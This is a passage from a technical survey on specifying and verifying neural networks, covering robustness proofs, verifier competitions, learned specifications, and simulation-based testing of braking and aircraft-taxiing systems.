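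The precondition measures the distance between two images by the largest change to any pixel, called the L∞ distance. All the pixels may change at once, each by up to ε in either direction. A common radius is 1/255, which allows each number in the image to move one step up or down among the 256 possible shades. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers. With three choices for each number, up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images lie within that radius of a single photograph, and people would struggle to tell any of them from the original. The L∞ distance also suits verifiers because the allowed images form a box, which linear constraints can describe.

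The property is local because no useful classifier could satisfy it at every image. A network that assigns more than one label must have a boundary between them, and images on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily similar.

The verifier searches the box for an image on which some other label scores at least as high as c. With ten labels, the query consists of nine conditions joined with "or", one for each other label. The network is robust if no such image exists, or equivalently, if its margin over each other label, the score for c minus the score for that label, stays above zero throughout the box.

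### Bound propagation on two pixels

A made-up classifier with two pixels, a and b, and two ReLUs is enough to show how verifiers decide such a query. Its margin for "cat" over "dog" is

h₁ = max(0, a − b),  h₂ = max(0, a + b),  margin = h₂ − h₁ − 0.75

In the original image both pixels are 0.5, so the margin is 1 − 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 and the answer is "cat". With ε = 0.1, each pixel can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

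Bound propagation sends whole ranges of values through the network instead of single images. The simplest version uses intervals:

1. a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2.
2. a + b lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so h₂ does too.
3. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.15.

A negative lower bound doesn't show whether the classifier is robust to small changes. The margin could reach −0.15 only if pixel a were 0.4 in the second step and 0.6 in the first. This is impossible because both steps use the same pixels, but the interval calculation doesn't track that.

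A tighter method keeps the bounds as formulas in a and b. The second ReLU is always active here, so h₂ is exactly a + b. The first is unstable, meaning that its input can have either sign, and no single linear formula describes it. But between −0.2 and 0.2 its graph never rises above the straight line joining its two end points, which gives

h₁ ≤ 0.5(a − b) + 0.1

With this substitution, the margin is at least 0.5a + 1.5b − 0.85, which has a minimum of −0.05 when both pixels are 0.4. The bound has improved from −0.15 but is still negative, because the line is up to 0.1 higher than the ReLU.

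The verifier now has to split on the unstable ReLU, as Reluplex does:

- If it is active, h₁ = a − b, so the margin is 2b − 0.75, which is at least 0.05.
- If it is inactive, h₁ = 0, so the margin is a + b − 0.75, which is also at least 0.05.

Both branches are positive, so the network is robust at this image within 0.1. It isn't robust within 0.15, because if both pixels darken to 0.35, the margin is −0.05 and the answer becomes "dog".

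Branch and bound repeats these steps on larger networks. The verifier calculates bounds, discards every branch whose margin is certainly positive, and splits the remaining branches on another unstable ReLU. For networks with few inputs, it may halve the input ranges instead. Every split can double the number of branches, so tight bounds save much work. Most verifiers first look for a counterexample by repeatedly changing the image in the direction that lowers the margin fastest.

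The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, is named after two refinements. It adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines (α) to tighten the bounds, and it uses multipliers (β) to include the conditions of each split, such as a ≥ b, when computing them. It processes many branches at once on graphics processors.

### Writing the question down

Verifiers could not be compared if each one had its own input format. Researchers therefore store the network in ONNX and the property in a language called VNN-LIB. An ONNX file contains a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications and ReLUs, together with the weights. The VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. In version 2.0 of the language, the two-pixel question looks like this, after an opening line with the version number:

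```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.4))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.6))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.4))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.6))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

X holds the two pixels and Y the margin. Daggitt announced this version on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out its theory the following May and list four faults in version 1.0:

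- It had no formal grammar, so different tools came to accept incompatible variants.
- It assumed one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, people had to merge them into a single file, which was then not the file that anyone would run.
- It had no number types, so a query could not state whether it concerned exact real numbers or, say, 32-bit floating-point ones.
- It had no formal semantics, so nobody could prove that a verifier interprets queries correctly or that a tool like Vehicle generates the right ones.

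Version 2.0 has a grammar, a type system and a semantics, and Roy and colleagues formalised all of it in Agda to check that it is consistent. A query can now declare several networks, several inputs and outputs, and values inside a network. It can also declare the same network twice and mark the copies as equal, so engineers can state that the bearing estimator is monotonic for all pairs of sensor windows. Marking the copies as equal also lets the verifier reuse one copy's bounds for the other.

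ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for a safety-related subset, but it had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues published. Roy and colleagues work around this by listing what a model format must define, including its number types and the function each model computes. VNN-LIB's semantics is complete once somebody supplies those definitions for a given version of ONNX. Until then, the meaning of a proof depends partly on how each verifier reads the network file.

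### The yearly competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers now run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 regular benchmarks, chosen by at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

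Ladner and colleagues report on the 2026 competition, which had 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. These are the results of the leading tools on the regular benchmarks:

| Verifier | 2025 score (of 1,600) | 2025 questions solved | 2026 score (of 2,400) | 2026 questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
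| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |

In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the 3,373 regular questions. It solved all of the questions about very small networks that classify sentences, which make up almost a third of the total, and 91% of the rest. Wehbe and Bak built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much splitting matters. It looks for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982.

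The penalty for a wrong answer can decide which tool wins a benchmark. On SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples designed to be hard to find, α,β-CROWN gave 59 right answers and one wrong one, scoring 440 points. Vibecheck gave 53 answers, all right, and won with 530 points.

However, a verifier loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, a type of image network, whereas α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's proposers had already removed images for which a strong attack found counterexamples, so a mistaken proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT may well be right on all 200, but its ten wrong answers on other benchmarks are a reason for caution. The organisers want verifiers to eventually supply proofs that others can check.

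In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. Since 2026 a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If its output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

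### Limits of scale

In both years the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGGNet16, a photograph classifier. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties in 2026, though some of these allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN did not settle 77 of 200 questions about them, partly because the proposers had removed the easy ones. Still, size alone is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on how much the input may change, how many units are unstable and which operations the network uses.

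The proposers shrank these transformers to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the shrunken models classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The object-detection benchmark similarly replaces most of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network. A proof about a reduced model doesn't apply to the full-sized one.

Developers can make a classifier easier to verify by including bounds in its training. Kaulen trained six networks this way for a 2026 benchmark and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Four of them illustrate the results:

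| Images | ε | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Widening the first network made it slightly more accurate but more than doubled the share of undecided images. Training for a radius of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points. Because requiring robustness to larger changes can reduce accuracy this much, developers need a good reason for the radius they choose.

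### Other properties and other networks

Roughly ten of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 test something other than robustness, including the safety properties of the aircraft networks. Another tests whether networks that predict settings for a power grid could break physical limits, such as the capacity of a line, by more than a tolerance. Two others cover controllers. One of these tests whether a drone's controller is stable throughout a region of states, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 of its problems. Other benchmarks cover database software, where a network predicts the position of a record with an error that must stay below a limit.

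Verifiers also cover more kinds of network than before. PyRAT added support for queries with several networks in 2026, and α,β-CROWN handles transformers and recurrent networks. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, extend a MATLAB tool to video, three-dimensional medical scans and networks that work on graphs, such as models of a power grid. They represent a set of possible inputs as

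x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with linear limits on the numbers α₁ to αₘ

For a photograph, c is the original and each v changes one pixel. For a video, a v can change values in several frames.

The directions can also represent changes to the network's weights. This is useful because developers often round the weights to save memory, so the network on the device differs slightly from the one they trained. Tumlin and colleagues changed the weights in one layer of a digit classifier by up to 0.2% of that layer's weight range, which is about the error from rounding to 8 bits. They proved that the classifier's answer stayed the same for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 using an earlier method.

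NNV3 can also check fairness, for example whether a credit decision stays the same when only a sensitive attribute of the applicant changes. For networks too large to analyse exactly, it has a probabilistic mode that runs the network on samples. This works for any architecture but gives only a statistical guarantee.

### Robustness as a requirement

A network that labels every image "cat" is useless, but it satisfies the definition of robustness at every image and for every ε because its output never changes. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by counting only images that the network also labels correctly, as in the table above, so this network would get credit only for images of cats.

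Without that check, a robustness proof can also guarantee a wrong answer. If the network classifies an image of a cat as a dog, the proof guarantees that it makes the same mistake on every image in the box.

A harder problem is that the proofs cover so little of what a camera will record. If someone photographs the same cat a second later and it has moved its head, many pixels will have changed by far more than 8/255. The new picture is outside the box, although it looks nearly the same to a person. As with the bearing estimator, checking more examples doesn't cover the space between them.

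The radius is mostly a convention. Benchmarks reuse values such as 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255 without basing them on measurements of camera noise. In the power-grid benchmark, the size of the allowed change was tuned by checking whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. This is a sensible way to create hard problems for verifiers, but it is unrelated to what a power grid needs. The two-pixel classifier is robust for any radius below 0.125 and not for larger ones or 0.125 itself, and the image does not determine whether 0.1 or 0.15 is the right radius to test.

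Local robustness still has advantages. It is precise, so every verifier can attempt to check the same property without anyone having to define the object classes formally. It also exposes faults that ordinary testing misses. One benchmark has three networks that read traffic signs, the best of which recognises over 96% of German test signs. Each network is checked on three images at five perturbation radii, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 cases. Each counterexample is an image that developers can inspect and use for retraining.

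The requirement makes most sense when somebody has a motive to make small changes. Malware writers alter their files slightly, for example by appending harmless bytes, so that a detector no longer recognises them. α,β-CROWN settled all 150 questions in the competition's malware benchmark, with 121 proofs and 29 counterexamples. How much the proofs help depends on whether the allowed changes match what attackers do, which malware researchers can investigate.

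Defenders of robustness also argue that it can support proofs about whole systems. VNN-COMP tests networks on their own, and Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a sister competition for networks that control a moving system. A robustness proof can serve as a lemma in a larger argument if someone shows that every input the system receives is within ε of an image the verifier has checked. This may be feasible for a sensor with a known maximum error, but not for a camera on a public road, because nobody can express its operating conditions in pixels. Researchers have therefore looked for sets of images that match real variation better than a box does.

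## Image requirements taken from networks, data and human vision

Any two MNIST images of the same digit differ in at least one pixel by well over 0.05 of the brightness range, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Proofs about all images within that radius of any training image would therefore not cover a single test image. A larger radius doesn't help, because it soon includes images that the network misclassifies. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) shows a test image of a 1 and the training image closest to it. An altered copy of that training image, which the network classifies as an 8, is closer to the original than the test image is.

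Geng and colleagues argue that defining a better set of images by hand is circular, because writing a proper specification over the input space is as hard as programming the task directly. Bollig makes a similar argument about pictures of dogs. The argument applies to complete specifications and doesn't rule out partial ones, such as the rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once.

Researchers have tried to avoid this circularity by taking specifications from trained networks, labelled data or experiments on people. A specification from any of these sources may have the same faults as the network it is used to check.

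### Activation patterns

Images of the same digit tend to switch the same ReLU neurons on and off, even when their pixels differ a lot. Geng and colleagues use this as a precondition. A neural activation pattern lists some neurons that must be on and some that must be off, and ignores the rest. The property to prove is

if the neurons match the pattern for 1, then 1 has the highest score.

To find the pattern for a class, they run the network on all training images of that class and count how often each neuron is on. A neuron enters the pattern if it is in the same state for at least a share δ of the images. They illustrate this with a network of six neurons that separates ten green points from ten red ones:

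| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 green points | on | off | off | on | off | on |
| 2 green points | on | on | off | on | off | on |
| **Green pattern, δ = 1** | on | any | off | on | off | on |
| 7 red points | on | on | off | off | on | off |
| 2 red points | off | on | off | off | on | off |
| 1 red point | on | on | off | off | on | on |
| **Red pattern, δ = 1** | any | on | off | off | on | any |

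No input can match both patterns, because neuron 4 can't be on and off at once. If δ falls to 0.9, neuron 6 joins the red pattern as "off", since it is off for nine of the ten red points. The tenth point then no longer matches. A lower δ therefore gives a stricter pattern that covers fewer inputs, as the results on the 10,000 MNIST test images show:

| δ | Images matching their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
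|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

These counts are only statistics, so a verifier still has to show that every input matching a pattern gets the right digit. The pattern helps by settling many of the on-or-off cases that the verifier would otherwise have to split. For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, Marabou proved the property over the entire input space, and the pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. With δ = 1 the pattern is too loose, and Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong digits even within a box of radius 0.2 around one training image.

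Colour photographs are harder. For CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues found no pattern at δ = 1, so they required less agreement among the training images and combined the resulting pattern with a box around each photograph. They checked only one wrong label per photograph. They tested seven photographs known to have counterexamples nearby. At δ = 0.9, Marabou proved the property for six of them with a radius of 0.012 and for three with a radius of 0.12.

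Many neurons in a pattern are unnecessary. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove neurons one at a time, running Marabou after each removal and leaving the neuron out if the proof still works. For the digit 0, this reduced the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised its coverage of the test images from 71.5% to 98.8%. (The 2022 paper gives the starting coverage for that digit as 79%.) The procedure needed 751 calls to Marabou. A faster version, which removes random groups of neurons, needed 33 calls and reached 93% coverage. The researchers could not verify patterns for VGG-19, a large photograph classifier, so they could only estimate them and test them on altered images that the network misclassified. The patterns rejected all of these images.

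The labels determine which images belong to which class, but everything else in a pattern comes from the network. The proof therefore shows that the network is consistent, in that it classifies an input as "1" whenever its neurons are in their usual state for a 1. If some 7s also match this pattern, the proof guarantees that the network misclassifies them. Removing neurons from the pattern can only add such cases, because a pattern with fewer neurons matches more inputs.

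Geng and colleagues show a test image labeled 7 that matches the pattern for 1. They blame the data set, because the image also looks like a 1 to people. That is fair for this image, but a person had to look at it, and the proof can't show whether the label or the network is wrong. They also call the verified pattern a candidate definition of the digit 1, but it defines only what this particular network treats as a 1, and it does so with a list of more than 700 neurons that people can't interpret well enough to dispute.

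### A second network as the specification

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let a second network stand for the part of the requirement that nobody can write down. Their example is a car that must slow down at stop signs. Let f be the network that drives the car and g a network trained only to recognise stop signs. The requirement becomes

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate", for every camera image x.

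They call g a specification network. A verifier can treat both networks as one larger network with a shared input, so Xie and colleagues needed only modest changes to Marabou. They wrote three kinds of property for small networks that read MNIST digits and German traffic signs:

- If g recognises a certain class, f gives the same answer.
- If an image resembles the training data, f is confident in its answer.
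- Two networks with different designs give nearly the same outputs.

In the second property, g is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It usually reconstructs images unlike its training data badly, so a small reconstruction error suggests a realistic image. Using the autoencoder makes counterexamples more useful. Marabou's counterexamples were often random noise without it, and none resembled a digit from the data set, whereas the examples that Xie and colleagues show with it do resemble digits.

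For the digits, Marabou timed out on one query and found counterexamples for all the others. For the traffic signs, it proved the first property and refuted the other two for every network. The traffic-sign images had only 256 pixels, and the specification networks for the first property had just three hidden layers of five neurons. Xie and colleagues suspect that the first property held because of the low resolution.

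The property may also hold because the specification network g never answers "yes", which would make it true whatever f does. The paper doesn't report how accurate its specification networks were. A counterexample shows that f and g disagree, but not which one is wrong. Both might be wrong about a stop sign half covered in snow, and then the proof would succeed.

Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. This would make f and g less likely to share a mistake, although both could still fail on the same difficult images. The car can't use g in place of its driving network, because g only recognizes stop signs. This narrower task would also let a regulator test g much more thoroughly than a whole driving network.

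### Rules learned from labelled data

Programmers have long used specification mining to infer rules for ordinary software from its code or behaviour. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) instead infers rules for a neural network from labelled examples. It trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the examples according to whether one input is above or below some value, so each final branch covers a box of inputs. The rule for a box requires the network to output the most common label among the examples in it or, for numerical outputs, a value within one standard deviation of their average. Existing verifiers can check such rules directly.

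The researchers tested AutoSpec on four tasks, none of which involves photographs. The F1 score in the table combines the accuracy of the rules with the share of the data they cover.

| Task | Inputs | Accuracy of AutoSpec's rules where they apply | AutoSpec F1 | Best other automatic method, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying points on a spiral | 2 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| Predicting network throughput | 4 | 71.9% | 83.6% | 87.2% |
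| Detecting network intrusions | 78 | 99.96% | 99.98% | 93.7% |
| Identifying radio beams | 4,096 | 43.2% | 60.4% | 16.7% |

Only the throughput task has a comparison with rules written by people. Under one of these rules, if the last four throughput levels were 0, 2, 4 and 6, the next should be 8. The rules had an F1 of 54% because they applied to only 41% of the test examples. Where they applied, they were right 90% of the time, compared with 72% for AutoSpec. Accuracy is probably more important than coverage for verification, since a wrong rule makes the verifier reject a correct network. AutoSpec had a lower F1 than a simple method that divides every input range into ten equal parts, but that method is impractical when there are many inputs, because 78 inputs give 10⁷⁸ boxes.

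Jin and colleagues attach a statistical guarantee to each rule. With N examples and 95% confidence,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − √(ln 20 / 2N)

For 50,000 examples, this subtracts about 0.55 percentage points. However, the measured accuracy counts every example outside a rule's box as a success. A rule that applies to ten of 50,000 examples and is wrong about six of them still scores 99.99%. This explains how all the radio-beam rules could pass the researchers' check of the guarantee while giving the wrong label for most of the test examples. The formula also assumes that the rule was chosen before looking at the data, but AutoSpec builds and measures each rule on the same examples.

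The rules don't depend on the weights of the network under test, so they can expose its mistakes. A verifier found a case where throughput had been rising steadily and a small network predicted a sharp fall. But the researchers had trained that network on the same data set that the rules came from, so any wrong labels or missing conditions would affect both. Jin and colleagues accept that noisy or biased data can produce false rules, and they point out that experts make mistakes too. They propose keeping only the rules that score well.

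The decision tree is a trained predictor, so checking a network against it resembles checking against a specification network that people can read. Where the tree is almost always right, as in intrusion detection, engineers could perhaps use it instead of the network. The tree is least reliable when there are thousands of inputs, as there usually are for images.

### Distortions that people tolerate

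Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base the requirement on measurements of human performance. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the network's answers either. The allowed changes can then be much larger than 1/255 per pixel.

To compare different distortions, the researchers needed one scale. Pixel distance doesn't work well, because brightening a dark photograph helps people and brightening a pale one makes it harder to read. They define the visual change as 0 if people can't see the difference or if it improves the image, and otherwise as

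visual change = 1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing estimate of how much of the picture's information survives. They used a checklist of hazards for computer vision to select eight distortions: frost, blur, noise, JPEG compression, and changes in brightness, contrast, colour balance and colour jitter.

About 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. For ImageNet photographs, the researchers collected 80,000 answers, half of them about undistorted originals. People's accuracy began to drop significantly at a visual change of 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for blur and 0.48 for colour jitter.

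The first requirement is that when distortion is below the threshold, a network's accuracy on the distorted images must be at least as high as on the originals. The second requirement, consistency, is that the network must keep its answer as often as it does for barely distorted images, which can be tested without labels. Hu and colleagues checked both by running the networks on random samples, so the results are statistical estimates, not proofs.

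None of the 13 image classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some of the drops in accuracy were small. On ImageNet photographs with frost, the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard classifier, fell from 99.6% to 99.1%. The drops were often larger on the smaller CIFAR-10 images, where one model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

The test is also stricter for networks than for people. The human threshold is the point where a drop in accuracy becomes statistically clear, but a network passes only if its results rule out any drop. A network with identical measured accuracy on distorted and original images would fail, because the margin of error still allows for a small drop. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy requirement may seem too hard, but they expect that training on suitably distorted images could help, since the tested models hadn't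 seen the full range of distortions.

Testing for consistency exposed a weakness that testing for accuracy alone had missed in one CIFAR-10 model, which was second best of seven at staying accurate under JPEG compression but the worst at keeping its answers the same. The researchers also found that a popular set of distorted test images covers too wide a range for some distortions and too narrow a range for others.

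This approach is arguably the most independent of the four, because its thresholds come from people who never saw the network's answers. The thresholds are hard to reuse, however, because they apply to one task and one kind of image. The threshold for frost, for example, fell from 0.84 to 0.61 for CIFAR-10's blurrier pictures. The requirements are also relative to the network's behaviour on the unaltered images. In the paper's small illustration, a classifier that is right about one image in three, both before and after the change, satisfies the accuracy requirement. The distortions alter the picture but not the scene, so the specification does not cover a car seen from a new angle.

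### Requirements in human concepts

People can also describe what they expect in an image without mentioning pixels. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, designed a small logical language for this. One of its rules is

predict(truck) implies wheels > ears

If the classifier answers "truck", its internal representation of the image should be closer to "wheels" than to "ears". To give these words a meaning, the researchers use CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images with captions. CLIP turns both images and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption point in nearly the same direction. Let z be the classifier's internal representation of an image. The researchers fit a map Mz + d that converts z into CLIP's numbers as closely as possible, and "wheels > ears" becomes

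cos(Mz + d, wheels) > cos(Mz + d, ears)

where the cosine measures how closely two directions agree. Both sides divide by the length of Mz + d, so it cancels and leaves a linear inequality in z. If the classifier's last layer is linear too, a verifier can check the rule with linear constraints and ignore the pixels and all the earlier layers. The proof then doesn't show that those layers detect wheels when a photograph contains them.

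In a follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) use such comparisons to find errors while the classifier runs. People first list the concepts that matter for each class. For a truck, these are "wheels", "text", "metallic", "rectangular", "long" and "tall", while the only concept for a frog is "wet". For each new image, the program compares all pairs of 18 concepts and checks whether the results look more like those of earlier correct answers or earlier mistakes. It judged about 80% of cases correctly, for both ordinary errors and deliberate attacks, which is useful for a monitor but far from a guarantee.

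Anyone can read these lists and object, for example, that wetness alone doesn't define a frog, so they are much easier to validate than activation patterns. But the method relies on CLIP to recognize concepts such as "wheels", and the researchers fit the map to the same classifier they are judging. A failed check may therefore mean that the classifier, CLIP or the map is wrong. Mangal and colleagues test statistically whether CLIP's scores agree with human understanding, which partly addresses this problem.

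The concepts that vision-language models give as reasons for their answers may not be the ones that affect those answers. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, asked several models to answer questions about images and explain their answers. They edited the concepts mentioned in each explanation and checked whether the answers and explanations changed accordingly. Across 120 examples, they found substantial gaps between the stated reasons and what affected the answers. The study tested explanations written in sentences, so its result doesn't directly apply to CLIP's similarity scores.

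*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) applies a similar test to single neurons. It proposes a concept for a neuron, constructs images based on that concept, and measures whether the neuron responds. Reliable neuron labels might eventually let people read an activation pattern as a list of concepts and identify what is wrong with it.

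## Emergency braking and runway taxiing, with requirements derived from the whole system

Activation patterns, mined rules and human thresholds all describe what a network should do with an image, but each description may be wrong. Seshia and colleagues suggest avoiding this difficulty by starting with the requirement on the whole car and deriving from it what the camera network has to do. The network still needs its own specification for testing, but they argue that this specification can be approximate.

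### A requirement with a margin

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, apply the idea to automatic emergency braking. A camera network looks for obstacles, and a controller brakes when a collision threatens. They write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how quantities change over time. "Never come closer than d" becomes

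G[0,T] (dist(t) ≥ d)

where G means "at every moment" and T is the length of the run. The companion operator F means "at some moment".

A run either satisfies this formula or violates it. The logic also has a quantitative reading, in which each run gets a margin, usually called its robustness:

margin = smallest value of dist(t) − d during the run

Let d be 5 metres. If the car's closest distance is 6.5 metres, the margin is 1.5 metres. If it is 3 metres, the margin is −2 metres, and the negative sign means the run violates the requirement. For compound formulas, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "not" flips the sign, F takes the largest value over time, and G takes the smallest. Margins in different units, such as metres and degrees, need scaling before "and" can sensibly compare them.

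Like Vehicle's training penalties, the margin can guide a search. A program can change the starting speed or distance slightly, keep the changes that lower the margin, and repeat until the margin drops below zero.

### From stopping distance to detection range

A made-up example shows how a requirement on the car becomes a requirement on its camera network. Suppose the car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, needs a time t to react, and then brakes at a constant rate a. It stops after

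v·t + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. To stop 5 metres short of the obstacle, the car must detect it at least 40 metres away. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the required detection distance rises to 65 metres.

This derived requirement shows which mistakes matter. Mistaking a cow for a car is harmless if the vehicle still brakes, and missing a lorry 90 metres away is also harmless. The network can even miss an obstacle several times in a row. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, the vehicle moves 2 metres between pictures, so a network that could first detect an obstacle at 50 metres can miss it five times before having to report it at 40.

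However, the requirement refers to the true distance, which developers know only in a simulator or when another instrument measures it. They can test a network against the requirement, but no verifier can check every possible picture of an obstacle 40 metres away. A network that reports an obstacle in every picture also satisfies the requirement, because the car then never moves, so engineers need a second requirement that limits needless braking.

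### Searching scenes instead of pixels

There are far too many possible images to search one by one, so Dreossi and colleagues first find out when the network's answer makes any difference:

1. Simulate the car with a perfect classifier and record the starting speeds and distances from which it never collides.
2. Repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starting points that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. They call these the region of uncertainty.
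4. Generate pictures that match this region and look for ones that the real network misclassifies.
5. Simulate the complete car with the real network from those starting points.

This approach is called compositional falsification because it analyses the network and the rest of the car separately and looks for violations rather than proofs. The second step assumes that a constant error is the worst case. That seems reasonable for braking, but a steering controller might cope better with a constant error than with one that keeps changing direction.

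In the fourth step, they vary the scene rather than individual pixels. They place a car on a desert road and change its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. Each scene is a point in a cube defined by these three values, and they spread 1,000 points evenly through the cube. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, often missed cars in the middle of the road. Starting at 27 mph and 45 metres from a dimly lit car there, the simulated vehicle crashed, with a margin of −23.86. When they moved the car to the side and changed nothing else, the margin was 9.09.

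Some mistakes had no effect. A second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, but the simulated vehicle relies on radar for anything within 30 metres. AlexNet's mistakes were also harmless from several other starting points, such as 28 mph at 50 metres. A test of the network alone would have counted all of these as errors.

The crashes also depend on the model of the vehicle. With the braking figures above, a car at 27 mph could stop in about 15 metres, well within radar range, so the simulated controller presumably brakes later or more gently. A counterexample shows that the combined system fails, but someone still has to decide which part to fix.

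### Scenic and VerifAI

Building a scene generator by hand for every project would be slow. Scenic is a domain-specific language for describing sets of scenes, in which a program gives probabilities for where things are and what conditions are like. Part of a program for an aircraft on a runway can look like this:

```
rd = Options({
  (0, 400): 0.2,
  (400, 1200): 0.4,
  (1200, 1600): 0.2,
  (1600, 2000): 0.2
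})
ego = Plane at (-8, 8) @ rd
```

The first lines sample the aircraft's starting distance along the runway, with 20% of the starts in the first 400 metres and so on. The last line puts the aircraft at that distance, up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline. The program is in effect a model of the environment, E, that a pilot could read and check for omissions.

The VerifAI toolkit draws scenes from such a program, runs them in a simulator and calculates the margin of each run. It can choose scenes at random, spread them evenly or use the margins of earlier runs to move towards failures. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced the toolkit for designing and analysing systems with AI components.

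### TaxiNet on the runway

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway or taxiway. It uses a picture from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A hand-written controller uses these two estimates to steer.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested it with VerifAI and the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because many test runs began further away, the researchers also used a weaker version:

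F[0,10] G (distance from centreline ≤ 1.5)

Within 10 seconds, the aircraft must get to within 1.5 metres of the runway centreline and then stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The Scenic program varied the aircraft's position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Boeing didn't tell the testers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they couldn't target conditions that the training images lacked.

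In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the weaker requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, all of them succeeded, so the fault lay in the network, not the controller.

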